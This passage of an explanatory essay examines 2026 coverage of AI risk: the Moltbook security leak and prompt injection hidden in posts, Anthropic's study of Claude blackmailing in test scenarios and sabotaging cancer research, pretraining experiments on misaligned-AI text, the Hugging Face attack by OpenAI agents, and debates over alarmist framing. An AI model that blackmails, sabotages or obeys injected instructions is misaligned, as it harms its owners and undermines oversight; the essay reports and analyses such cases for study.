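Moltbook was dangerous for a less dramatic reason, which was poor security. Within minutes, Wiz's researchers found a key in the website's code that opened the entire database. The database contained 1.5 million API keys (codes that let a program act as a particular account), 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, some of which included passwords to other services. Anyone could also rewrite existing posts. Wiz contacted Moltbook late on 31 January, and the site fixed the last known flaw a little over three hours later.

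The ability to rewrite posts mattered because agents read them and may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden there, a technique called prompt injection. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reports that the programmer Simon Willison warned about agents that can access private data, read untrusted material and send messages out. One malicious post could make such an agent hand over its owner's files or empty a cryptocurrency wallet. Nolan also describes 14 fake add-ons for OpenClaw that infected computers.

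Kahn cites an analysis that found hidden instructions in 2.6 per cent of posts, about six times the share that Li classed as anti-human before the shutdown. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, an owner whose agent had joined the site had far more reason to worry about stolen keys than about a manifesto. Nolan's headline put the security risks first. Live Science and the Associated Press also covered them, but under headlines about purges and plots, which misrepresented the kind of risk more than its size.

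### Intentions, old plots and screenshots

In all three stories, people explained a machine's output by attributing a motive to it. Facebook's bots used a shorthand, and calling it "secret" made it sound like an attempt to hide. Batra told Kahn that people keep ascribing intention to things that have "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations", and that this reveals more about people than about bots.

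The bots' behavior had a different cause each time. Facebook's bots changed their language because training rewarded successful deals. Kahn argues that the agents on Moltbook had finished their training and were probably writing what a bot might be expected to write on such a forum. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, similarly told the Associated Press that models have learned from both Reddit and science fiction, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will produce something like a Reddit comment about AI. The site also suggested that agents start discussions about "AI/agent life", which readers could mistake for a spontaneous interest.

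This explains what agents say better than what they do. Kahn concedes that agents with access to software tools could do real damage whether or not they meant to. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander sets aside whether the agents really care about what they write and asks whether their posts have real causes and effects. By that standard, the purge manifesto was empty, because none of these accounts describes an agent acting on it. The attack by OpenAI's agents five months later clearly met the standard. Readers who had learned from Moltbook that such stories are always fake would have been wrong about the attack.

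Familiar stories also suit headlines. Most people know the story of a machine that turns on its makers, so an editor can convey the whole idea with the word "plotting". Most readers would need an explanation of "Misconfigured database exposes agents' credentials" to see why it is worrying.

The evidence in these stories was also easy to detach from its context. People can share a few lines of garbled dialogue or a colonel's anecdote without mentioning the experiment or the conference it came from. A Moltbook screenshot didn't show who owned the agent, what instructions it had received, or even whether the post existed. Readers could share the screenshot with one click, but to check it they had to find the account and trace its owner.

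### Do the stories shape the machines?

If language models learn from what people write about AI, frightening stories could help produce the behaviour they describe. Batra called the behaviour of Moltbook's agents "an echo of an echo of an echo", noting that they had probably read coverage of his own 2017 experiment.

In May 2026, Anthropic published a similar explanation of Claude's blackmail. A post on X, quoted by Palat in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, gave the original source of the behaviour as "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical account, is more cautious and specific. It says that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

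In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and in post-training, developers shape how it behaves. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail scenario therefore fell outside what the model had practised, so it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued the story.

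They offer three main pieces of evidence:

- Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the public summary, describes a scaled-down version of the post-training on a smaller model. Misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which suggests that post-training hadn't caused the problem but hadn't fixed it either.
- In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It seemed to expect less of AIs in general than of the character it had learned to play.
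- Further training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

All of this evidence is indirect, because good stories might improve a model whatever made it misbehave. Another remedy used conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. It included no fictional AIs to counteract the evil ones, yet it reduced misbehaviour on the tests to roughly zero. The model could also have learned blackmail from stories about humans. To show that "evil AI" text was the cause, Anthropic would have to remove that text and train the model again.

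Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did something similar with much smaller models in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI, then tested whether each chose a well-behaved or a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The documents they added matched one set of questions but not the other. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

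| What the model read | Matched questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI affected these models, and ordinary web text made them worse than text with little about AI in it. Adding more bad examples had a modest effect that didn't extend to the other questions. After post-training, the model that had read the extra bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary web text, although the team found that bad examples added late in training could have a lasting effect. The models were also choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting inside a company's email system.

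Neither team isolated the effect of news coverage. Tice and colleagues removed news, fiction and research about AI together, and the documents they added imitated news articles, academic papers and film plots. The form of a document may matter, since in a side experiment long fictional stories about good AIs worked much less well than short, article-like documents. If the same were true of bad examples, a factual-sounding report about AI systems plotting in secret might influence a model more than a novel would. But the article-like documents also resembled the test questions more closely, which could explain the difference.

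Coverage of the blackmail test can't have caused the original blackmail, because the headlines came afterwards. Older stories, such as the ones about Facebook's bots and the Air Force drone, could have been in the training data, but nobody has measured their effect.

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) stayed close to Anthropic's technical post and kept the words "most likely". The Next Web (2026) added Reddit threads about Skynet and "earnest think-pieces about misalignment" to the suggested causes, and wrote that Claude "did what the stories said it would do".

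Even if news coverage plays a part, the experiments don't suggest journalists should write less about dangerous AI for the models' sake. In Tice and colleagues' tests, adding good examples worked much better than removing the existing discussion, and developers can add those examples themselves. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, even though the old stories are still online.

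## Who supplies alarming and dismissive claims, and what do they gain?

The stories about plotting bots came from garbled chat logs, screenshots and a colonel's thought experiment. The AI warning that caused the greatest stir of 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had worked at two of the leading companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

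The post drew more than 170 million views and set off the media storm of September 2026. Within days, critics accused Coxon's supporters and the AI companies of spreading fear for their own benefit. Many who dismissed the warning also had something to gain.

### From a post to a storm

The most detailed timetable of the first day comes from a hostile source, *Follow the Power* by the political commentator Alexander Muse, published by Amuse on X.

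| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September, 7.46 pm | The *Wall Street Journal* publishes an exclusive about the resignation |
| 8.04 pm | Coxon posts the thread |
| By about 8.20 pm | Three AI safety advocates have shared it with comments |
| 9.27 pm | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorses it |
| 9 September, morning | Senator Bernie Sanders cites it, and Governor JB Pritzker follows 42 minutes later |
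| By about 8 pm | The thread has passed 123 million views |

Coxon's account had hardly posted before the thread. The blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that the thread's audience was 28 times larger than that of the post in which Jan Leike, a much better-known safety researcher, announced his resignation from OpenAI. Views on X, like headline impressions, overstate the number of readers.

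About 70 per cent of the views came in the first 24 hours, but the story kept spreading elsewhere. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*, the billionaire Bill Ackman called the post worrying, and Andrew Yang and the commentator Krystal Ball shared their concerns. On 9 September Coxon gave interviews to Fox News and CNN's Anderson Cooper. The celebrity site TMZ took a calmer message from the CNN interview, telling readers in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) that they didn't have to worry about AI wiping out the world "yet".

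Company leaders then gave reporters a new story almost every day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and on 12 September he published an essay proposing that the leading companies slow down together. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* also reports that President Trump said a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail America needed, and that China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

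Reactions like these can keep a media storm going after the event that started it, because an outlet that missed the resignation can still cover the president's response. Sanders invited senators to a private briefing. In October, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, the speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on AI safety bills.

The warning changed as people repeated it. Coxon had written about what AI developers believe could happen, but many summaries presented this as his own prediction. TRT Haber changed "by the end of the decade" to "within 10 years", which more than doubled the timeframe. Hubinger had put the chance that AI kills humanity at more than 10 per cent, and retellings differ on whether that meant this decade or the next ten years.

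### What had prepared the ground

Hindustan Times says Coxon brought attention to a pile of worrying developments that had not drawn the world's attention on their own. The most important was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, which also influenced Coxon. He had moved to Anthropic in May because he thought it was more open about safety than OpenAI. After the attack, he took his concerns to his managers and considered a job in safety research, but concluded that even this would make him "complicit in the race".

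Other people were already making similar arguments. Joe Benton, who was on the same British mathematics team as Coxon at school, left Anthropic's safety team in late August and later wrote that "we may not survive this". Five days before Coxon's post, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and pause advanced AI development. On the evening of Coxon's post, people were also sharing a podcast interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed AI killing everyone.

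Coxon's warning therefore reached reporters who could connect it to a recent break-in and politicians who had a bill to promote. This may explain why he attracted so much more attention than Leike, who was more senior. The blunt wording and the organised help must have mattered too, but with only one case, nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

### Who helped

The first allegations of coordination appeared within two days, in Bolt's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026). On 24 September, the technology and politics publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon as the post spread. According to Asianet Newsable, the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September.

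The firm represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has also represented the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of people who warn about extinction.

The conservative site RedState compared the report with Coxon's statements. According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties on going public, and Coxon replied, "Not at all." Coxon told the *Washington Post* that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it.

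The email is dated the day after the post, so it doesn't contradict what Coxon told the *Post*. His answer to Fox is harder to defend, because even the group chat was a kind of outside help. RedState also reports that the firm booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to coincide with Coxon's. If the firm did so before 8 September, it knew the announcement was coming, but that wouldn't show Coxon had hired it. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

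According to Coxon's account in Hindustan Times, he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. One of them was Kokotajlo, who told him that quitting was right and was later among the first three advocates to share the thread. The timing of the *Wall Street Journal* story means that somebody had told the newspaper beforehand. Advance notice is a common way to announce news, but it means Coxon was not a lone employee whose post happened to catch on.

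Muse also traces the funding of the three advocates' organizations, Encode AI, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. For the AI Policy Network, Muse cites a grant to the similarly named AI Policy Institute without explaining the connection. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large investment round, in 2021, so he has a stake in the company and funds groups that spread a warning about it. Muse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post.

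Some of the other evidence is weak. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted Coxon were foreign, but Coxon is British and most X users live outside the United States. David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had attacked the blackmail tests, suggested that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. Critics cite a scholarship of about $20,000 that Coxon received in 2022 from a programme funded by another early Anthropic investor. Muse accepts that this proves nothing. Anyone who holds this theory also has to explain why Coxon spent most of three years building models at OpenAI, where a friend who thought the work might be dangerous tried and failed to talk him out of it.

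Coxon can be sincere and still have had professional help. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, describes Coxon's fear as heartfelt and the publicity as well orchestrated. Pirate Wires reported on how the warning reached the public and did not challenge its content. Asianet Newsable points out that the report doesn't show that Coxon made anything up.

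### Fear as a sales pitch

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that the danger could be real and the warning could still work as an advertisement. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, writes that companies are spending vast sums on a business that may not be profitable, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering stock market flotations at valuations of around a trillion dollars. On this argument, investors will accept such prices only for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and nothing sounds more powerful than the ability to end civilisation. Customers may also assume that a technology that powerful can handle everyday tasks such as their email.

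Parts of Coxon's thread read like a pitch to investors who believe in the technology. He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and transform any field overnight.

Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, so a speaker's sincerity doesn't refute the argument. But if fear sells AI, companies should use it in their own advertising, and Serazio's research suggests they prefer to be reassuring. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The commercials show AI organising book clubs and helping with eulogies.

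The companies with the most to sell are not always the loudest in warning about AI. Nvidia supplies chips to much of the industry and would profit from a belief in AI's boundless power, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has condemned alarming predictions. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposes a broad slowdown.

Anthropic would not have chosen the publicity it got from Coxon's resignation. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Coxon accused the company of acting irresponsibly and that Hubinger agreed, adding that it had no plan yet. The communications trade site ContentGrip, in *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, treated the episode as a public relations failure and described the colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon as Anthropic's main problem. Townhall cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's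 share filing would list a backlash against AI as a risk to the business. Companies list many risks in such filings, some of them remote, but they don't usually list publicity that helps them.

Departing employees are a harder case for the theory, because a person who has given up shares in a company gains nothing by raising the share price. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic stock. He kept his shares in OpenAI, however. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, when a Stanford professor asked him in November why he didn't give them up, he agreed that they were "blood money" but said he liked money. He has not disclosed what they are worth. Coxon made a real sacrifice at Anthropic, but he still has a financial interest in the industry. If Serazio is right,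 Coxon's warning increased the value of his OpenAI shares, though they will probably lose value if it leads to strict regulation.

Amodei's support for legal limits also counts against the idea that the warnings are only advertising. A company that wanted to look powerful could issue warnings without inviting inspectors into its offices or asking Congress to make audits compulsory. Nobody seems to have measured whether the September warnings attracted investors or customers. Serazio has identified a plausible side effect of the warnings, but the evidence doesn't show that it motivated them.

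### Fear as a bid for regulation

Sacks argues instead that the purpose of alarming claims is to build support for legal limits. Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain influence over the body that regulates them and use its rules to keep out competitors. Townhall's example is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which did not approve a single new major airline in 40 years.

Sacks had been making this argument about Anthropic long before Coxon resigned. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his statements. In May 2025 he said that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic exaggerated them far beyond the evidence to win headlines. That October he accused the company of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he compared a proposed system for testing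 models before release to queuing at the Department of Motor Vehicles, the American licensing office known for delays. He called Coxon's resignation "orchestrated", Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, and accused the leading companies of wanting to form a cartel.

In his essay, Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators desks, access badges and laptops at the leading companies, and names METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, as the kind of organisation that should do the job. He asks Congress to require transparency and independent audits. He also suggests that the government help arrange talks between the companies, because competitors who agree on how fast to develop their products may be breaking antitrust law.

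If honest concern and self-interest would both lead a company to ask for regulation, the request isn't evidence for one motive over the other. The details of the proposed rules are more informative, because a company seeking regulatory capture would favor rules that hurt its rivals more than itself.

Townhall notes that Amodei's essay doesn't mention product liability, which would make companies pay for harm their systems cause. An audit costs roughly the same whatever a company's size, so a large company can easily afford one, but Anthropic's liability would grow with its business. This is a reasonable point in Sacks's favour.

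The argument that regulation would hurt Anthropic's rivals is weaker. Meta, which Townhall names as the competitor most at risk, could afford auditors more easily than Anthropic could. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, while Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025. Startups might suffer more, but rules that apply only to the largest models would spare most of them.

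Open models are a more serious problem. Meta and others have released models that anyone can download and run, and developers can't recall or monitor them afterwards. A law requiring developers to be able to withdraw their models would therefore ban open ones without mentioning them. Amodei says he opposes a blanket ban. Sacks thinks open models are "the ultimate target". Lawmakers could test this by checking whether a bill gives developers of open models any realistic way to comply.

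Sacks also doubts METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR in August, so the doubt is fair, although an evaluator would be of little use without experienced AI researchers.

Regulatory capture explains some of the proposals better than it explains the warnings. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence, which Coxon says Anthropic is racing to build, and a ban would hurt the leading companies most. If pre-release testing created long queues, Anthropic would have to wait in them too. Sanders had announced his bill before Coxon resigned, and Sacks himself doesn't think Sanders planned any of it.

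### Motive and truth

A speaker can profit from a claim that is true. Fire alarm companies benefit from the fear of fire, for example, but house fires are a real danger. Still, a speaker's motive does affect how much a listener should learn from hearing the claim, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real. An impartial expert would issue a warning 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 20 per cent if it were not. After a warning, the reader should raise the estimate to about 31 per cent (0.08 divided by 0.26). Now suppose the reader learns that the expert is paid to issue warnings and would do so 80 per cent of the time whether or not the danger were real. The warning then carries no information, so the estimate should return to 10 per cent. It should not fall to zero, because the expert's bias isn't evidence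 against the danger.

Motive matters most when listeners have to take someone's word. Only people inside the companies can report what their colleagues say in private, so Coxon's claim that AI developers fear for humanity depends partly on his honesty. Hubinger and others have supported that claim, and paddo reports that colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate". Their agreement is evidence of what they believe, but they could all be wrong about the future.

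The forecast relies much less on Coxon's word. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and when *Wired* asked whether the company was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." Muse complains that the press treated a forecast like a leaked secret, a fair criticism of any outlet that called Coxon a whistleblower. Coxon rejects the word because he revealed no company secrets. Calling him one makes the evidence seem more certain than it is, because it implies that he had seen proof of something hidden.

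### What dismissal earns

Huang and Zuckerberg run companies that a slowdown could hurt. Trump argues that America must keep advancing to stay ahead of China, and China's leaders have an equally obvious interest in ignoring American calls for restraint. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes a lasting alliance of convenience between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley. The title refers to Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, which he co-hosts, so his arguments also bring him an audience and political allies. These interests don't make any of them wrong, but the calculation about the paid expert applies to them too, so a chip seller's assurance that chips are safe shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

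Sacks sometimes makes alarming claims too. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that his biggest worry is a company that trains a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He calls this "a recipe for Frankenstein". This resembles the fear of losing control that he accuses Anthropic of exaggerating, but here he presents Anthropic as the source of the danger.

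Journalists who dismiss the warnings may have no shares to protect, but they too compete for readers. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, by the technology writer Bode (2026), opens with a request for paid subscriptions, then accuses the press of chasing clicks with "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish". Bode argues that talk of extinction makes AI products seem more capable than they are, prepares the way for protectionist laws and distances executives from their bad decisions. He says it also lets news outlets attract an audience without challenging anyone powerful. He thinks AI could kill many people, but for more ordinary reasons such as corruption and weak regulation.

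Some of this is persuasive, but Bode misrepresents Coxon's warning in ways that make it easier to dismiss. He writes that Coxon's main concern is that software has already become sentient and is thinking about killing everyone. In the thread, Coxon warned about systems that companies might build within a few years, and the passages that news outlets quoted don't mention sentience. Bode also mocks Coxon for having spent only four months at Anthropic, without mentioning Coxon's years at OpenAI.

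The science writer Ball (2026) makes a more careful case under an equally combative headline, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere and blames journalists for not questioning them properly. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. No one seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10 per cent either, a number Ball suspects had no basis.

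Ball also criticizes excessive optimism, such as the forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease within about a decade.

Ball is less convincing about the attack itself. Citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, he points out that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. He concludes that the model was not out of control, because the staff could have turned it off if they had been paying attention. Ball rightly holds OpenAI responsible, but a company that doesn't notice what its agents are doing has temporarily lost control of them, even if the off switch works.

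Ball also observes that claims of doom or utopia will always get more clicks than a description of AI as a useful tool that produces a lot of rubbish. Calling a fear "stupid" is an extreme claim too, and it appeals to readers who are tired of the subject. On the "distraction" in his headline, Ball cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who thinks talk of existential threats may create a smokescreen for harms that are already happening. Researchers can test that claim because it is about how audiences respond.

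### How much evidence does a catastrophe need?

The journal *Nature* made a similar argument in a 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. It also suggested that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Sacks, by contrast, believes such warnings are a ploy to bring about regulation. Fear could conceivably delay some rules and hasten others, but critics who are confident about the industry's motive disagree about what it is.

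The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answered the editorial with the risk-management principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In the simplest version, a precaution is worth taking if the probability of the disaster times the damage exceeds the cost of the precaution. If the damage is a thousand times greater, a probability a thousand times smaller justifies the same precaution.

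Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather might cause the rubber seals in the booster rockets to fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated the real risk at about 1 in 100.

Price suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of human extinction from AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. Even at that level, the expected loss among eight billion people would be 800 lives. Hubinger's estimate is at least a million times higher.

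Price accepts that there are major scientists on both sides and doesn't claim that those who fear extinction are right. But the two sides need different amounts of evidence, because one mistake can be much worse than the other. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Anyone who wants others to set aside a possible extinction needs to be extremely sure, and Price argues that *Nature* cannot have had the expertise to be that sure. He also sees no reason to choose between present and future risks, because good regulation has to deal with both.

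Price has a stake in this debate as well. In 2012 he co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, the investor whose grants Muse traced. However, readers can check Price's reasoning for themselves, so his argument doesn't depend on their trusting him.

The main objection to acting on tiny probabilities whenever the stakes are large enough, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone can then demand action by describing a terrible enough disaster. A stranger who threatens to kill a trillion people unless you hand over your wallet is almost certainly lying, but multiplying a tiny probability by a trillion deaths could make handing it over look sensible. News coverage makes this problem worse, because if editors required less evidence for bigger disasters, people who wanted publicity would have a reason to predict the biggest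 disaster they could think of.

Price replies that people should rely on experts to filter out the absurd cases, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. But Ball thinks those probabilities have no basis. Price answers that experts often have to make rough judgements without statistics, as the *Challenger* engineers did. The comparison is limited, because those engineers had designed the part they were worried about and had foreseen its failure months earlier. Nobody has that kind of experience with a superintelligence, because nobody has built one.

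The principle also requires different amounts of evidence for different precautions. Journalists who investigate an imaginary danger waste some time, so even a small probability that the danger is real justifies asking Hubinger how he reached his number. Hiring outside evaluators costs more, but still little compared with the harm they might prevent. A ban like the one Sanders and Casar proposed could delay medical advances or help a rival country take the lead, and these losses might be very large. A ban therefore needs stronger evidence than outside evaluation does, even though both are meant to prevent the same disaster.

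## Does alarming coverage change what people believe?

Critics who call talk of extinction a smokescreen assume that it diverts people from harms that are already happening. If this distraction hypothesis is right, people's concern about those harms should fall after they read such coverage. Researchers have tested this directly. They have also tested whether frightening headlines frighten people at all, which critics of alarmist coverage mostly take for granted.

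Reading that AI could cause a catastrophe makes people somewhat more likely to believe it, and there is little sign that it makes them care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. But researchers who followed Dutch news readers through most of 2023 detected no effect of the tone of coverage on the readers' opinions.

### Three experiments with headlines

The main test of the hypothesis is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about existential threats, each with a few opening lines. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI might do. The researchers registered their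 hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick out the best-looking results afterwards.

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. They came to think that this question combined several things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In Study 3 they asked all three questions. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average answer.

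| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The clearest effect is in the top row, where the headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. The average would rise that much if one reader in four moved up a single step and the rest didn't change their answers. In Study 3, which used a ten-point scale for the same question, the increase was 0.31 points and the evidence for it was weaker.

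The existential headlines didn't change people's priorities. In Study 3, all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, even though existential harms include human extinction, which suggests that people don't use such scales very literally.

### The result that points the other way

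One figure in the table supports the critics. In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. Taken alone, a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and even if all 69 were false, three or four would probably pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. After a correction for multiple tests, the result's p-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 cut-off.

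Study 2's result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment, and Study 3 did so with 4,800 new participants. The rating rose by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. That is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but a small fall is still possible. The two studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Participants rated one statement of each kind in Study 2 and all the statements in Study 3.

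Some other results suggest that worries about AI reinforce each other. In Study 1, the existential headlines also made participants see AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. That increase persisted after the correction, although a smaller increase in Study 3 did not. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues for this view in general, and cites Hoes and Gilardi as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

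That is too strong, and so is the title of the research article on the effects of headlines. In their results section, Hoes and Gilardi write only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was also more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

The design also limits what the experiments can show about clickbait. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in tone or politics. This was sensible, but it removed the cliffhangers and exaggeration that critics complain about. The experiments tested sober coverage of extinction. A headline such as "We Are Already Past The Point of No Return" might have had a larger effect, or readers might have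 dismissed it.

Participants read everything in one sitting and answered at once, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. They were also volunteers on a paid survey site who had agreed to read items that most people would scroll past. The control group read nothing about AI, so comparing the groups can't separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of being prompted to think about AI. That prompting may be why concern about immediate harms rose in Study 1.

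The rating scales are a subtler problem, because someone can give a high rating to every danger on a list, whereas the distraction hypothesis is about scarce attention. After reading about extinction, a person might rate algorithmic bias as highly as before but stop reading articles about bias. In their first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the dangers, but their published test of the hypothesis relies on ratings.

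### Distraction in politics and funding

Institutions may be distracted even if individuals are not, because a newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against a simple form of the hypothesis, that individuals are distracted, but leave open what happens to political agendas, research money and regulators' attention. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

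*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional version into premises and finds most of them unsupported. One premise is that talk of existential risk leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI. As a counterexample, the paper cites California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who acted on present-day problems but remained critical of proposals about future ones.

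Immediate harms did not vanish from politics in 2023, the year hundreds of scientists and executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. President Biden's executive order that October still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But three of the four round tables on risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November covered subjects related to existential risk. These examples can't show how much attention or money immediate harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction, and no experiment is likely to settle that.

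### Ten months of Dutch news

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) studied people in the Netherlands who chose their own news, unlike participants in experiments, who read what researchers give them. They wanted to know whether there was a moral panic, a burst of public concern out of proportion to the threat, and whether the news had fuelled it.

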